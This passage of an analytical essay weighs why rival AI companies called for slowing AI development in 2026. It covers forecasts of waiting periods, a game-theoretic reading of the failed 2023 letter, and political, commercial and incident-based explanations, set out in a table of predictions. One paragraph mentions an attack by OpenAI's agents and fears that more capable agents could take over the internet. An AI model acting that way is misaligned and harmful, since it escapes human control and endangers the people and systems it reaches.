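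Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent. Both also assume that companies apply the waiting periods throughout the acceleration. Even so, both fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, while Lifland sees some value in practicing the method.

These are forecasts, and nobody has yet measured a slower pace. METR's fieldwork at Anthropic ended on October 29, only seven weeks after the September statements and a month before the company announced its waiting period. To detect a slowdown, researchers would need the same measurements from each company before and after it changed course: dates of training runs, computing power used, the time from training to internal use, and gains on a stable set of tests. They would also need to estimate what would have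 happened otherwise, since a company could postpone a training run because it was short of chips.

### Quiet phase or changed circumstances

At first sight, the record resembles the repeated game, in which an open phase can follow a quiet one. The 2023 letter failed, no leading company called for a pause for the next three years, and then rivals agreed in a single day.

The letter was not an attempt in the model's sense, however, because no leading developer slowed in 2023 and so nobody learned how many would have been enough. It was more like the outsider's announcement in Shurchkov's experiment, which made little difference unless several equilibria were possible. Its failure is consistent with a quiet phase, but equally consistent with the companies seeing no benefit in slowing even together.

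Amodei's explanation supports the second interpretation. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, time had become more valuable because researchers could study much more capable systems. In the model, this would be a change in the payoffs, not better evidence about a fixed θ. If the benefits and the required share both changed greatly in three years, developers could have learned very little from the failure in 2023 about their chances in 2026.

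It is also unclear whether anything in 2026 counts as an attempt to slow. A company gives up little by signing a statement, and Morris and Shin's analysis of talk implies that it may encourage restraint in its rivals without planning any itself. Anthropic's two steps in November are real commitments, but their estimated effects are small. An open phase does not require anyone to slow, so the model would fit either a slowdown in 2027 or none at all. Its resemblance to events is therefore weak evidence for the model.

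The speed of agreement in September looks more like a chain of visible moves, in which each statement made the next one safer, than like staggered awareness, in which labs notice acceleration at different times. Anthropic described its acceleration in June and Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, did so in late November, almost six months later, but those are the dates they spoke, not necessarily when they noticed. Hassabis had also endorsed Amodei's direction a month before Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, so his endorsement probably did not depend on evidence of acceleration there.

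### Rival explanations and how to test them

Incidents may explain more than gradual learning does. Amodei attributes the September essay to faster progress since the summer and the attack by OpenAI's agents. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* adds attempts to misuse AI for biological weapons and a gradual shift in opinion as more scientists gave warnings. A former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had warned a few days earlier that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Public events like these reach all companies at once, so they can change what each company expects of the others as well as how dangerous it thinks AI is.

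Political pressure is another possible explanation for the statements. Berkowitz notes that they came 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators saw an advantage in tougher rules and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a mandatory pause. Companies that expected regulation may have preferred to propose their own.

Commercial motives are harder to judge. Anthropic's warning in June came days after it had confidentially filed to go public, and the headline in 智东西 described it as a company about to go public that was urging others to pause. Warnings about a product's power can advertise the product, and strict rules can burden small companies more than large ones. But AI stocks fell after the September statements, and Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share offering because of its safety work. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of its waiting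 period, which might mean investors expected the wait to cost little, though a single day's price change is too noisy to show this.

Each explanation leads to different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning after a failed attempt | Executives became surer how many rivals had to join before they called for a slowdown | The 2023 letter had no effect on their estimates |
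| Changed risks | Support for slowing rises with measured capability, even without incidents | Companies that see no new risk are just as quick to support slowing |
| Incidents | Calls follow serious incidents and fade when none occur | Executives had already decided to call for a slowdown before the incidents |
| Commercial or political motives | Calls follow share offerings and proposed laws, and commitments stay cheap | Companies accept large losses that their rivals don't match |

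Dated internal records could distinguish some of these explanations. The most useful would show when each company's leaders changed their minds, what evidence they had seen by then, and how many rivals they thought had to join a slowdown. Regular confidential surveys of executives could collect the same information from now on. Data on how much revenue and computing power each company gave up would show whether it was willing to accept losses to slow down.

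One sequence of events cannot confirm any of these explanations. Suppose learning after a failed attempt would produce a letter, a lull and a new wave of calls 60 percent of the time, and a simple response to incidents would produce that sequence 50 percent of the time. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely would now favor the first by only about 55 to 45. More than one explanation may also be true.

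If the current effort failed after some companies had slowed down at a real disadvantage to themselves, that would be a better test of what explains the record. In the repeated game, developers would then stop trying to coordinate a slowdown for a while, even if the evidence of danger kept growing. If changed risks explain the record, calls for a slowdown should become more frequent as AI improves. If incidents explain it, the next wave of calls should follow the next serious incident, even if the last attempt had failed recently.
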